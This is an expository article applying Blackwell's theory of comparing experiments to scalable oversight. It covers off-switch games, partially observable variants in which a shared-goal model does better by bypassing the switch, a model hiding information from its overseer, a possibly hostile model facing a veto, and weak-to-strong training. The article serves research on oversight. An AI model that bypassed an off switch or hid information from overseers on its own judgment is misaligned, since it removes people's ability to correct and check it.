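# What a less-informed overseer can learn about a better-informed AI system

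## How one source of information can be better than another

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their *overseer*, which may be a person, a committee or another AI system. An overseer trains a model, questions it, grades its answers or tests it, and in each case the model may have information that the overseer lacks. The statistical theory of comparing experiments, which the American mathematician David Blackwell founded in 1951, defines exactly what it means for one party to be better informed than another. Economists have long used the theory to study contracts and markets, and Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, lists AI alignment among its current applications.

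Suppose a model has written some code and an overseer must approve or reject it. The *state* is whether the code is good or bad. Neither party observes the state directly, but each observes a *signal* about it. The overseer skims the code and forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, while the model, which wrote the code and ran it many times, forms a more reliable one. An *information structure*, which statisticians also call an experiment, is a table with the probability of each signal in each state. The *prior* is the probability the overseer assigns to each state before seeing a signal. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the signal to produce the *posterior*, the probability of each state given what the overseer saw.

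### A worked example

Suppose that good and bad code are equally common, so the prior is 1/2, and that the model's signal is right 90% of the time in either state. The overseer gets its signal from the model's through a faulty channel. With probability 3/4 the overseer has the same impression as the model, and with probability 1/4 the opposite one. The overseer is right when the model is right and the channel faithful, or when the model is wrong and the channel happens to flip the mistake back:

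0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

A signal that one can produce from another signal in this way, by adding noise or merging values but without looking at the state again, is a *garbling* of it. The description of the channel is the *kernel* K, a table in which K(x, h) is the probability that the overseer sees h when the model sees x. Here K has 3/4 where h matches x and 1/4 where it does not. If P(x | s) is the model's information structure and Q(h | s) the overseer's, then Q is a garbling of P when some K satisfies

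Q(h | s) = Σₓ P(x | s) K(x, h)

for every state s and every signal h. The same K has to work in every state. A kernel that changed with the state would smuggle in fresh evidence. Noise is optional, though. An information structure without any noise amounts to a partition of the states into groups that the observer cannot tell apart, and a garbling may simply merge two of the groups.

The value of a signal depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. With no signal, the overseer's expected payoff is at most 1/2. Its own signal raises this to 0.7 and the model's would raise it to 0.9, so the two signals are worth 0.2 and 0.4. Annie Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), show that in general, a two-valued signal that is right with probability q is worth q − 1/2 for this decision.

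In a version with unequal stakes, rejecting bad code gains 1, rejecting good code loses 10, and approving yields 0 either way. Rejection is then worthwhile only if the probability that the code is bad exceeds 10/11, about 91%. An unfavourable signal raises that probability to 70% for the overseer and 90% for the model. Since both are below the threshold, each would approve the code whatever signal it received. Neither signal is therefore worth anything for this decision, even though the model's is much more accurate.

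A more informative signal can fail to improve decisions even when the stakes are equal. The same lecture notes compare one look by a reader who is right 75% of the time with two independent looks by that reader. Two looks are more informative, but accuracy stays at 75%. If they agree, the decision is the same as after the first look alone, and if they disagree, the posterior returns to 1/2 and the overseer might as well stay with the first look. An exercise in the notes, based on work by Meyer from 1991, makes the second look useful by biasing it towards confirming the first. At the largest bias the exercise allows, the second look never overturns a correct verdict and catches half of the wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 87.5%.

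### Blackwell's theorem

The value of a signal varies greatly from one decision to another, but Blackwell's theorem gives the exact condition under which two signals can be ranked without naming the decision. An information structure Q is a garbling of P if and only if every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs and prior, does at least as well with P as with Q. P is then above Q in the *Blackwell order*.

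In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell took the idea of comparing signals across all decisions from unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that a garbling is never better for anyone than the original signal, but proved the converse only for two states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof of it, and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

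The easy direction needs no calculation. Suppose the overseer's signal is a garbling of the model's, and the overseer has some rule for turning its signal h into an action. Anyone who holds the model's signal x can copy the overseer by looking up x in the table K, drawing an artificial h with the probabilities given there, and applying the overseer's rule to it. In each state, the artificial h has the same distribution as the real one, so each action has the same probability, and the expected payoff is the same for any prior and any payoffs. The holder of x can therefore always do as well as the overseer, and may do better by using x directly.

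The converse says that if no suitable K exists, the overseer's signal gives a higher expected payoff than the model's in some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* proves this geometrically, following an argument by de Oliveira. Any rule for using a signal produces a table with the probability of each action in each state. If rules may randomise, the tables attainable with the model's signal form a closed convex set. Now let the available actions be the possible values of the overseer's signal. The overseer can attain the table Q by naming what it saw. Any rule that attained Q from the model's signal would be a kernel K that makes Q a garbling of that signal. No such K exists, so Q lies outside the convex set, and some hyperplane separates the two. The hyperplane has one coefficient for each pair of action and state. If these coefficients are the payoffs and all states are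 equally likely, the overseer's expected payoff is strictly higher than that of anyone who relies on the model's signal.

The theorem has an equivalent version in terms of beliefs, in which the better signal spreads the posteriors further apart without moving their average. In the example, a favourable impression makes the overseer 70% confident that the code is good. Given that impression, the model is 90% confident with probability 3/4 and 10% confident with probability 1/4. These average to 70%, because the overseer's belief equals its expectation of the model's belief.

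Blackwell applied the order to a practical sampling problem. An investigator knows what share of a population has characteristic H and what share has characteristic S, and wants to find out whether the two are independent or associated to a specified degree. The investigator can sample from those with H, those without H, those with S or those without S. Blackwell showed that sampling from the rarest of these four groups is best, whatever decision depends on the result. This applies to an auditor who suspects that code from one unusual source is more often faulty. If code from that source and faulty code are both uncommon, and code from the source is the rarer of the two, it is best to sample from the source.

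### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Such clear rankings are uncommon. Suppose the overseer also has an automatic alarm, which sounds in 30% of bad cases and never in good ones. Someone who rejects code only when the alarm sounds is right in all of the good cases and 30% of the bad ones, or 65% overall. The alarm is therefore less accurate than both the model's 90% signal and the overseer's 70% signal.

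Yet no garbling of the model's 90% signal reproduces the alarm, which never sounds when the code is good. An imitation alarm would have to sound, with some probability, after at least one of the model's two signals. Because the model is wrong 10% of the time, both signals occur when the code is good, so the imitation would sometimes sound on good code. For two-valued signals and two states, Blackwell reduced the comparison to a check of posteriors: one signal ranks above another exactly when the interval between its two posteriors contains the other's. The probability that the code is good runs from 10% to 90% under the model's signal and from 30% to 70% under the overseer's, so the model's signal ranks above the overseer's. Under the alarm, the probability runs from 0% when it sounds to about 59% when it does not. Neither this interval nor the model's contains the other, so the Blackwell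 order does not rank the alarm against the model's signal.

The theorem implies that the alarm is the better signal for some decisions. The table below gives the expected gain per case from each signal when rejecting bad code gains 1, rejecting good code loses c, and approving code gains 0.

| Loss c from rejecting good code | Model's signal (90% accurate) | Overseer's signal (70%) | Alarm (65%) |
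|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

At c = 1, the figures match those for the equal-stakes decision. As wrongful rejection becomes more harmful, the two fallible signals lose their value, while the alarm loses none. Blackwell noted that with two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. The alarm catches more bad code than the model's signal if false alarms must stay under about 3.6%, but the model's signal catches more if a higher rate is acceptable.

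Accuracy also depends on the prior. If only 10% of the code is bad, decisions based on the alarm are right 93% of the time, and decisions based on the model's signal are right 90% of the time, which is no better than approving everything. That three-point gap is as large as the alarm's advantage can get. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) uses a measure from the statistician Lucien Le Cam called *deficiency*. The deficiency of one information structure relative to another is the smallest error, in the worst state, with which a garbling of the first can reproduce the second. It equals the most that the second can gain over the first in any decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The model's signal can be used to approximate the alarm by sounding an imitation on 30% of the unfavourable signals. The imitation goes off in 3% of good cases instead of none and in 27% of bad cases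 instead of 30%, an error of 0.03 in each state. No other imitation does better, so the model's signal falls just short of being above the alarm.

With three or more states, small changes to a source can more easily break the ranking. Blackwell considered a two-valued signal that comes up with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three successive states. It ranks above another two-valued signal only if that signal's probability in the middle state is exactly halfway between its probabilities in the outer two. The ranking also often fails when sources are specialised. In an example of Wang's, one source reveals whether the state is the first of three, and another reveals whether it is the third. Each is better for its own question, so the Blackwell order cannot rank them.

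### A signal that one could imitate may still be worth having

The garbling condition compares the model's table with the overseer's and does not depend on how the two signals vary together. This matters because people who call an overseer "less informed" often conflate two claims. The first is that somebody with the model's signal could *imitate* the overseer's. The second is that the overseer's actual signal is *redundant*, meaning that somebody who has the model's signal learns nothing more about the state from it. Redundancy requires a Markov chain from the state to the model's signal to the overseer's, in which the state affects what the overseer sees only through what the model sees.

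The faulty channel satisfies both claims. If the overseer instead reads the code directly, with the same 70% accuracy but with errors independent of the model's, neither table changes, so the overseer's information structure is still a garbling of the model's. But the overseer's signal is no longer redundant. When both signals are unfavourable, the odds that the code is bad are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, a probability of 95.5%, compared with 90% on the model's signal alone. When the signals conflict, the model is right with probability 79.4%.

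*Transitional Conditional Independence* (Forré, 2021) states that one experiment is a garbling of another if and only if *some* joint distribution with the given tables makes the weaker signal independent of the state once the stronger one is fixed. The actual joint distribution may be a different one. Liang's notes illustrate this with two instruments. One reports the state plus noise of variance 1, and the other reports the state plus noise of variance 2. The noisier reading is redundant if its noise is the better instrument's noise with more added, but it provides extra information if the two noises are independent.

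The 90% and 70% signals can be related in many ways. The table below shows four of them, and its last column gives the value of having both signals in the decision where rejecting good code loses 10.

| How the errors are related | Signals agree | Model right when they agree | Model right when they disagree | Value of both at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's signal is the model's, flipped with probability 1/4 | 75% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
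| Errors are independent | 66% | 95.5% | 79.4% | 0.165 |
| The two are never wrong together | 60% | 100% | 75% | 0.30 |
| The model is wrong only when the overseer is too | 80% | 87.5% | 100% | 0.10 |

At c = 10 each signal alone is worth nothing, but the pair is worth something in three of the four arrangements. In the equal-stakes decision, pooling doesn't help in any row. The overseer's signal is never strong enough to overturn the model's, so accuracy stays at 90%. An overseer who judged pooling only by counting correct verdicts would wrongly conclude that its own reading added nothing. The agreement rate is a better clue, and the overseer can measure it without finding out which code was good. If the errors follow the same pattern in good code as in bad, this rate and the two accuracies are enough to identify the row.

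Someone who knows the two accuracies but not the joint distribution could plan for the worst case. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff across all possible correlations. With two states and two actions, that strategy uses the best single source and ignores the rest. In the paper's example, treatment raises the payoff by 30 for a Covid patient and lowers it by 20 for a flu patient. Doctors know how often each disease produces a cough and how often it produces a fever, but not how often the symptoms occur together. Treating based on the cough alone guarantees 8.5 per patient, treating based on the fever alone guarantees 6.5, and no rule that combines them guarantees more than 8.5. For the 90% and 70% signals, the worst case is the top row, and the cautious policy is to follow the model.

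The opposite policy is to assume independence. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, prove that the outcome of a vote or debate among language models is a garbling of the models' combined evidence. They then estimate what that evidence supports by multiplying the models' posteriors, which beat existing voting and debate methods on six question-answering benchmarks. The product is exact when the evidence is independent but overconfident when it overlaps. If the top row of the table is the true one, multiplication gives 95.5% confidence after agreement, when the correct figure is 90%. At c = 10, an overseer who trusted the product would start rejecting code and lose an average of 0.0375 per case, whereas approving everything would have lost nothing.

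A signal that is truly redundant given another can become useful when a third source is available. In the faulty-channel example, the third source could be a log that records only whether each of the overseer's impressions was correct. The log alone gives no information about the state, because the overseer errs equally often on good and bad code. Combined with the overseer's signal, it reveals the state, but combined with the model's signal, it leaves accuracy at 90%. Anyone with the log would therefore prefer the overseer's signal to the model's. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives the condition that rules out such reversals. One signal is more valuable than another, whatever else the decision-maker can observe, exactly when each of its values either reveals the state or determines the value of the other signal. The model's signal does neither, because it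 leaves both the state and whether the channel flipped uncertain. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) shows that two ranked experiments can always be modelled so that the better-informed party knows everything the other knows and more, but that this is sometimes impossible for a larger collection.

### Less evidence, or less ability to use it

So far the overseer has known less because it had less evidence. For example, the model ran the tests and the overseer saw a noisy version of the results. But two parties can also read the same file and only one of them find the flaw. A weaker model that labels training data for a stronger one often reads the same text as the stronger model but learns less from it.

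Blackwell's theory directly covers only the gap in evidence. Its decision-makers apply Bayes' rule perfectly and without effort, so two readers of the same file count as equally informed. The theory can still describe a less able reader if we treat that reader's conclusion, instead of the file, as the signal. The conclusion is then a garbling of the file, and the 70% figure can represent it. But this description leaves out a possible remedy. An overseer who still has the file can reach a better conclusion with help, whereas more thought about a noisy signal cannot restore what the noise removed.

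Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures the difference. Classical information theory has a rule, the data processing inequality, by which no computation on some data can increase the information it contains about anything else. By that standard an intercepted message in cipher is as informative as its plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues fix instead a family V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average prediction loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, that any rule in V achieves for Y when it has X to work with, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss without X. The usable information from X about Y is then

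I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only the rules a human reader can apply, the ciphertext has almost no usable information and the decrypted text has much more, so decryption creates usable information without adding any evidence.

As a toy example, suppose a program is unsafe exactly when one of two settings is on and the other is off, and each setting is on half the time, independently of the other. Together, the settings determine whether the program is unsafe, so they contain one full bit of information about it. An overseer who can consider only one setting at a time learns nothing from them, because each setting alone is independent of whether the program is unsafe. If someone else computes whether the settings match and tells the overseer the result, the overseer gets the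 full bit.

Recent work extends the idea from prediction to learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It excludes content that merely looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. What the observer can learn also depends on the order in which the data arrive. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies these ideas to checking scientific results that AI systems produce, where the information that is accessible also depends on the observer. Explanations, worked steps and well-chosen summaries can therefore inform an overseer who already has all the evidence. The overseer can sometimes verify this help. For instance, anyone can check a proposed decryption of a textbook RSA message by encrypting it again with the public key,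 even though they could not find the decryption themselves.

The model itself is usually best placed to give such help or to hand over missing evidence. Blackwell's theorem concerns what someone could do with the model's signal if they had it, but an overseer instead has the model's report, which is a garbling of that signal through a kernel that depends on how the model behaves. If the model reports its signal unchanged, the report is right 90% of the time. If it reports half of its unfavourable findings as favourable, the report is right 70% of the time, no more often than the overseer's own impression. An unfavourable report then still means a 90% chance that the code is bad, but a favourable one means only a 63% chance that it is good. If the model calls everything good, the report contains no information about the code. The theorem ranks these reports once the kernel is fixed, but which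 kernel a model will use depends on what it has to gain from the overseer's decision.

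## An off switch held by someone who knows less

A model has the least reason to misreport when its goals match the overseer's exactly. Researchers who study off switches usually start from this case and ask whether the model would still let the overseer switch it off. If the overseer has less information than the model, it sometimes would not.

### The original off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI system deciding whether to take an action worth U to its overseer. The system can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can *defer*, announcing the action and waiting for the overseer to allow it or press the switch. Both parties receive the same payoff, but only the overseer knows U.

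An overseer who always chooses correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, waiting gains the model

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the model assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the action being worth 1 and a 10% probability to it being worth −1. Acting at once yields 0.8 on average, while waiting yields 0.9 because the overseer would block the action if it were harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this gain to the value of information, because the overseer's choice reveals the sign of U and free information cannot hurt a party that wants the same outcome.

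The incentive shrinks if the overseer makes mistakes. In the example, waiting is worth 0.9 − e if the overseer chooses wrongly with probability e. The model should wait only if the overseer errs less than 10% of the time, which is how often the model would err by acting alone. A model that is certain of U will wait only for an overseer who never errs. The original paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the model might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the model's choice depends on five statistics.

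In all of these versions, the model is unsure what the overseer wants, but the overseer knows everything that the model knows.

### When each side knows half

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. The moves stay the same and the payoff is still shared, but each party sees only its own signal about the state.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. An overseer wants to delete some files, and the model has code that might do it. The overseer knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the model knows whether the code is legacy (made for version 1.0) or modern (made for version 2.0). The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields the following.

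| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the model always waits, the overseer has to judge by the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the overseer stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the overseer allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

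Under the best pair of policies, the model runs legacy code without asking and waits for the overseer only when the code is modern. The overseer's rule does not change, but the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the overseer would have stopped because it might have been modern. With full information, the two would run the code only where it works, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

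So a model that shares the payoff of a perfectly rational overseer still does best by bypassing the switch half the time, even though the model is the worse judge. If it decided every case alone, the payoff would be only 1/2, less than the overseer achieves alone.

A single yes-or-no message would solve the problem. If the model can report to the overseer which type of code it has, it can always wait, and the overseer will reach the full 2. The overseer could instead report the version and let the model decide, which works just as well.

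### When one side's observation is redundant

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the overseer's observation adds no information to the model's, some optimal pair of policies has the model never defer. If the model's observation adds no information to the overseer's, some optimal pair has the model always defer. The original off-switch game is an example of the second case.

To see why, suppose that the overseer's observation is redundant and that the model would wait after seeing x. The model can instead simulate the overseer's observation and response, as in the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem, and redundancy keeps the payoff the same. It does not need to randomise, because for each x either acting or switching off is at least as good as a mixture of the two. If the model's observation is the redundant one, the overseer can simulate the model's observation and response in the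 same way.

The model can leave the switch working and the pair can still do as well as under "never defer." For this to happen, the model switches itself off whenever the action looks bad and otherwise waits for an overseer who always says yes. The switch is then useless but harmless, because asking doesn't lower the pair's payoff in this game.

The result requires the overseer's signal to be redundant given the model's, and it is not enough for the overseer's information structure to be a garbling of the model's. Suppose the signals are again 90% and 70% accurate, the action is rejecting the code, and rejecting good code loses 10. With the faulty channel, no policy gains anything. With independent errors, the model waits for the overseer when its own signal is unfavourable and switches itself off when it is favourable. The overseer then allows the rejection only if its signal is also unfavourable.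 This policy gains 0.165 per case, the same as pooling the two signals, while a model that always or never waits gains nothing. Someone who knew only that the model ranks higher in the Blackwell order might remove the switch and lose the entire gain.

### More information can mean less deference

One might expect a model to defer more as the overseer learns more. The payoff does improve steadily with information, but deference does not.

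A garbling of two parties' observations is *independent* if each party's new observation is a noisy version of its own old one, with separate noise for each party. It is *coordinated* if a random draw that doesn't depend on either observation selects one of several independent garblings. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya proved in 2010 that one pair of observations does at least as well as a second pair in every game with a common payoff exactly when the second is a coordinated garbling of the first. The easy half of the proof is the copying argument behind Blackwell's theorem. Parties with the better observations can add the noise themselves, using a shared coin toss for the random draw, and then follow the policies they would have used with the worse observations. They don't need the coin, because at least one outcome of the toss does at least as well as the average, and they can agree in advance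 to act as if it had occurred.

A garbling that mixes the two parties' observations can make them better off. In an example that Garber and colleagues adapt from the 2010 paper, two coins are tossed and each party sees one of them. The action gains 2 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match, and the best achievable expected payoff is 3/4. If the overseer instead learns only whether the coins differ, and the model learns nothing, the expected payoff rises to 1. These new observations can be computed from the old ones alone, but they give the overseer a combined result that the parties would otherwise have had to communicate to obtain.

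Even when more information raises the payoff, the model may defer less. A variant of the File Deletion Game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number, the model always waits, the overseer allows the code only on version 2.0, and the payoff is 1. If the overseer sees the whole number, it can also allow code B on version 1.1. This is safe only if the overseer knows that the code is not A, so the model now runs code A without waiting and waits only with code B. The payoff rises to 4/3, and the model defers half as often.

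Making a model less informed can also make it defer less. In another example, a model offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. For a novice, the attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. Only the programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert. A model that can tell all three bug levels apart acts alone when there are many bugs and otherwise defers to the programmer, and the average payoff is 11/6. A model that cannot tell "some" from "many" defers only when there are few bugs, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

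Communication also has uneven effects. If the overseer can report its whole observation, the model never needs to wait, but restricting what the overseer can say doesn't always increase deference. In one of the paper's games, removing the overseer's only yes-or-no message makes the model wait in fewer cases. Another game is meant to show that giving the model one extra message can turn constant deference into very rare deference. With the payoffs as printed, however, the model can still always wait and reach the new optimum of 39/4 by sending the same message for two of its three observations. Raising one of the twelve payoffs by half breaks this tie, and the claim then holds.

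In each of these cases, extra information lets the two parties take the action in a better set of situations, which may require the model to wait more often or less often. An overseer who knows the model's policy also learns something about the code whenever the model waits and asks. The paper leaves open how often such games arise in practice.

An overseer who draws no conclusion from the model's decision to ask can even do worse by knowing more. Suppose there are three equally likely situations and two equally likely types of code. In the first situation, either type gains 1. In the second, type A gains 2 and type B loses 3. In the third, either type loses 4. An overseer who can distinguish all three situations allows the code only in the first, for an average payoff of 1/3. An overseer who can recognise only the third allows the code in the other two, where it is worth 1/4 on average.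 The model can then block all type B code itself, which brings the average payoff across the three situations to 1/2. A helpful model would therefore prefer the less-informed overseer.

### A helpful model that hides information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies when a model that shares the overseer's aims should hide something from the overseer. An action *interferes* with the overseer's observations if some other action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff, but gives the overseer a more informative signal in the Blackwell order.

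In the paper's main example, a user who wants to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips, asks for a list of the available versions and must choose one. The model knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software, but it can communicate this only by removing entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Each removal, taken alone, makes the list less informative. But a user who knows the policy can infer that the remaining versions will work, which the full list would not have shown.

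The paper proves that this holds generally. Some games have no optimal solution without interfering actions, but there is always an optimal policy that does not interfere when judged as a whole. Interfering actions also become unnecessary if the model has no private information, or if it can send the overseer unlimited messages without drawbacks. According to the paper, this second condition is probably unrealistic, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

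When the overseer is less ideal, a model has other reasons to interfere with what the overseer sees. It may need to learn a preference that the overseer's ordinary choices do not reveal. For example, a user may strongly prefer one kind of computer to another but only ever have to choose between computers of the same kind. If the model disguises one of the options as the other kind, it can learn the preference from the user's choice and use it in later decisions.

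The overseer may also choose noisily, making more mistakes when less seems to be at stake. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the better setting and the size of the difference, while a short summary gives only the better setting. A user with the summary expects a difference of 4 and rarely errs. A user with the manual sometimes learns that the difference is only 1, and then errs more often. At the noise level in the paper's example, the summary yields 3.93 on average and the manual 3.86.

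Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of one attribute that the overseer could see and another that only the model might see. The model could hide some of the products. When it had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. The more private information it had, the more it helped to hide products, up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the overseer knew about it. When the overseer chose almost at random, it was best to hide four of the five, which amounts to making the choice for the overseer.

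An overseer who knows the model's policy can keep well-calibrated beliefs even when the model hides information. An overseer who doesn't know the policy can't tell from a list of versions whether the model removed some because they were incompatible or because it would rather the user not install them.

### When to let an expert decide

An overseer rarely knows a model's whole policy and may know only how the model's opinions tend to relate to the truth. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when somebody should prefer an expert's decision to their own in every decision problem. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. The expert chooses using the expert's own probabilities and the payoffs of the person who defers.

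A traditional answer, Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probabilities as soon as you learn them. This is too strict for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true, and you think they are equally likely. The expert will give A a probability of 0.9 if A is true, and will give B a probability of 0.8 if B is true. If you learn that the expert gave A 0.9, you should become certain of A rather than adopt the 0.9, so Reflection fails. Yet the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you should let the expert decide. A popular weaker principle, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. This is too lenient, because it allows you to defer to an "anti-expert" who always gives the truth a probability of only 0.2.

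The authors' own condition, *Total Trust*, lies between the two. For every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t, it requires

E_you[X | E_expert[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t as well. This condition provably holds exactly when you would let the expert make any decision for you, and exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours under every scoring rule that rewards honest estimates. You can also trust an expert only on particular questions. For example, you might rely on a weather forecaster about rain, but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

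Since Total Trust is an inequality, it allows an expert to be too cautious but not too confident. Suppose a model has a signal about code that is right 90% of the time, and the overseer has no signal. The overseer scores 0 by approving everything, gains 1 when bad code is rejected, and loses c when good code is rejected. The table shows the overseer's score per case when the model decides, depending on how reliable the model believes its signal is.

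| Reliability the model assumes | c = 1 | c = 6 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The underconfident model misses an opportunity at c = 6 but never leaves the overseer worse off. At c = 10, the overconfident model does worse than an overseer who knows nothing. All three models have the same signal, so they rank equally in the Blackwell order, but delegation relies on how each model interprets that signal.

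An overseer with useful evidence of its own also needs to be careful about deferring to the model. Suppose the overseer has a 70% signal whose errors are independent of the model's, the signal is unfavourable, and c = 0.2. Rejecting the code outright yields 0.64 on average, while letting the model decide yields 0.624. The model is better informed and correctly calibrated, but it doesn't have the overseer's signal, so it approves some code that should be rejected given both signals.

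Shared aims matter as much as calibration. Suppose a model knows that its signal is 90% reliable, but assigns a loss of 1 to a wrongful rejection when the overseer's loss is 10. It rejects code on every unfavourable signal, and the overseer again loses 0.05 per case. At c = 10, its decisions are identical to those of the overconfident model, so the overseer cannot tell from them which fault the model has.

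### The case for keeping a veto

The redundancy result assumes that the overseer and the model share a payoff. Under that assumption, if the overseer's observation adds nothing, using a veto can only lower the payoff or leave it unchanged, which might seem to count against giving the overseer a veto over a better-informed model. But Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so a policy that maximises it by avoiding shutdown can still be undesirable.

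A rough calculation shows how much doubt about a model's aims is enough to justify a veto. In the earlier faulty-channel example, the overseer's signal is right 70% of the time and adds nothing to the model's signal, which is right 90% of the time. Running good code gains 1 and running bad code loses 1. A model that aims to maximise this payoff proposes code whenever its signal is favourable, which gains 0.4 per case on average. If the overseer vetoes every proposal for which its own signal is unfavourable, it blocks a quarter of them and the average gain falls to 0.3.

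Now suppose there is a probability m that the model is hostile. A hostile model recognises all the bad code and proposes only that, causing a loss of D each time the code runs. Half of the code is bad and the veto blocks 70% of it, which saves 0.35D per case. The veto is therefore worth using if

0.35 × D × m > 0.1 × (1 − m).

The value of m must exceed about 22% if D = 1, but only about 3% if D = 10. These figures somewhat overstate the case for the veto, because a hostile model could propose the bad code that looks best, and the overseer would then block less than 70% of it. Waiting for the overseer's answer may also cause delays, which the off-switch games don't include.

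The overseer can keep the veto without using it on every bad impression. The alarm in the earlier code example sounded on 30% of bad code and never on good code. An overseer who vetoes only when such an alarm sounds never blocks useful work, so the veto does no harm if the model shares the overseer's aims. If the model is hostile, the veto still saves 0.15D per case.

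## A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

The overseers in the off-switch games judged proposals from an existing model. An overseer can also act earlier, by labelling the examples on which the model trains. An overseer who knows less than the model will get some labels wrong, but in experiments the model often ends up more accurate than its labels. How much more accurate depends on both how many mistakes the labels contain and whether the model can predict those mistakes.

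### Small models supervising large ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem before anyone had a superhuman model to supervise. They used a small language model in place of the human overseer and a large one in place of the superhuman model. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

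They first fine-tuned a small model, in some experiments about as capable as GPT-2, on questions with correct answers. This *weak supervisor* then labelled a fresh set of questions, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model, the *strong student*, on those labels alone. To find out what the student could have achieved, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct answers. The accuracy of this copy is the *strong ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

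PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

In nearly every setting the student outperformed its supervisor, but the size of the gain varied greatly between tasks.

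| Task | PGR with plain training | Most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into yes-or-no questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest student and smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size |
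| Reward modelling (predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer) | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

In bootstrapping, the small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which then labels examples for an even larger one. This worked for chess, where training a model directly on the small model's labels did well only when the two were close in size. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling.

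The poor result in reward modelling is the most worrying, because developers use reward models to train chatbots from human judgments. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably scale badly to superhuman models, but did not settle why the results on language benchmarks were so much better.

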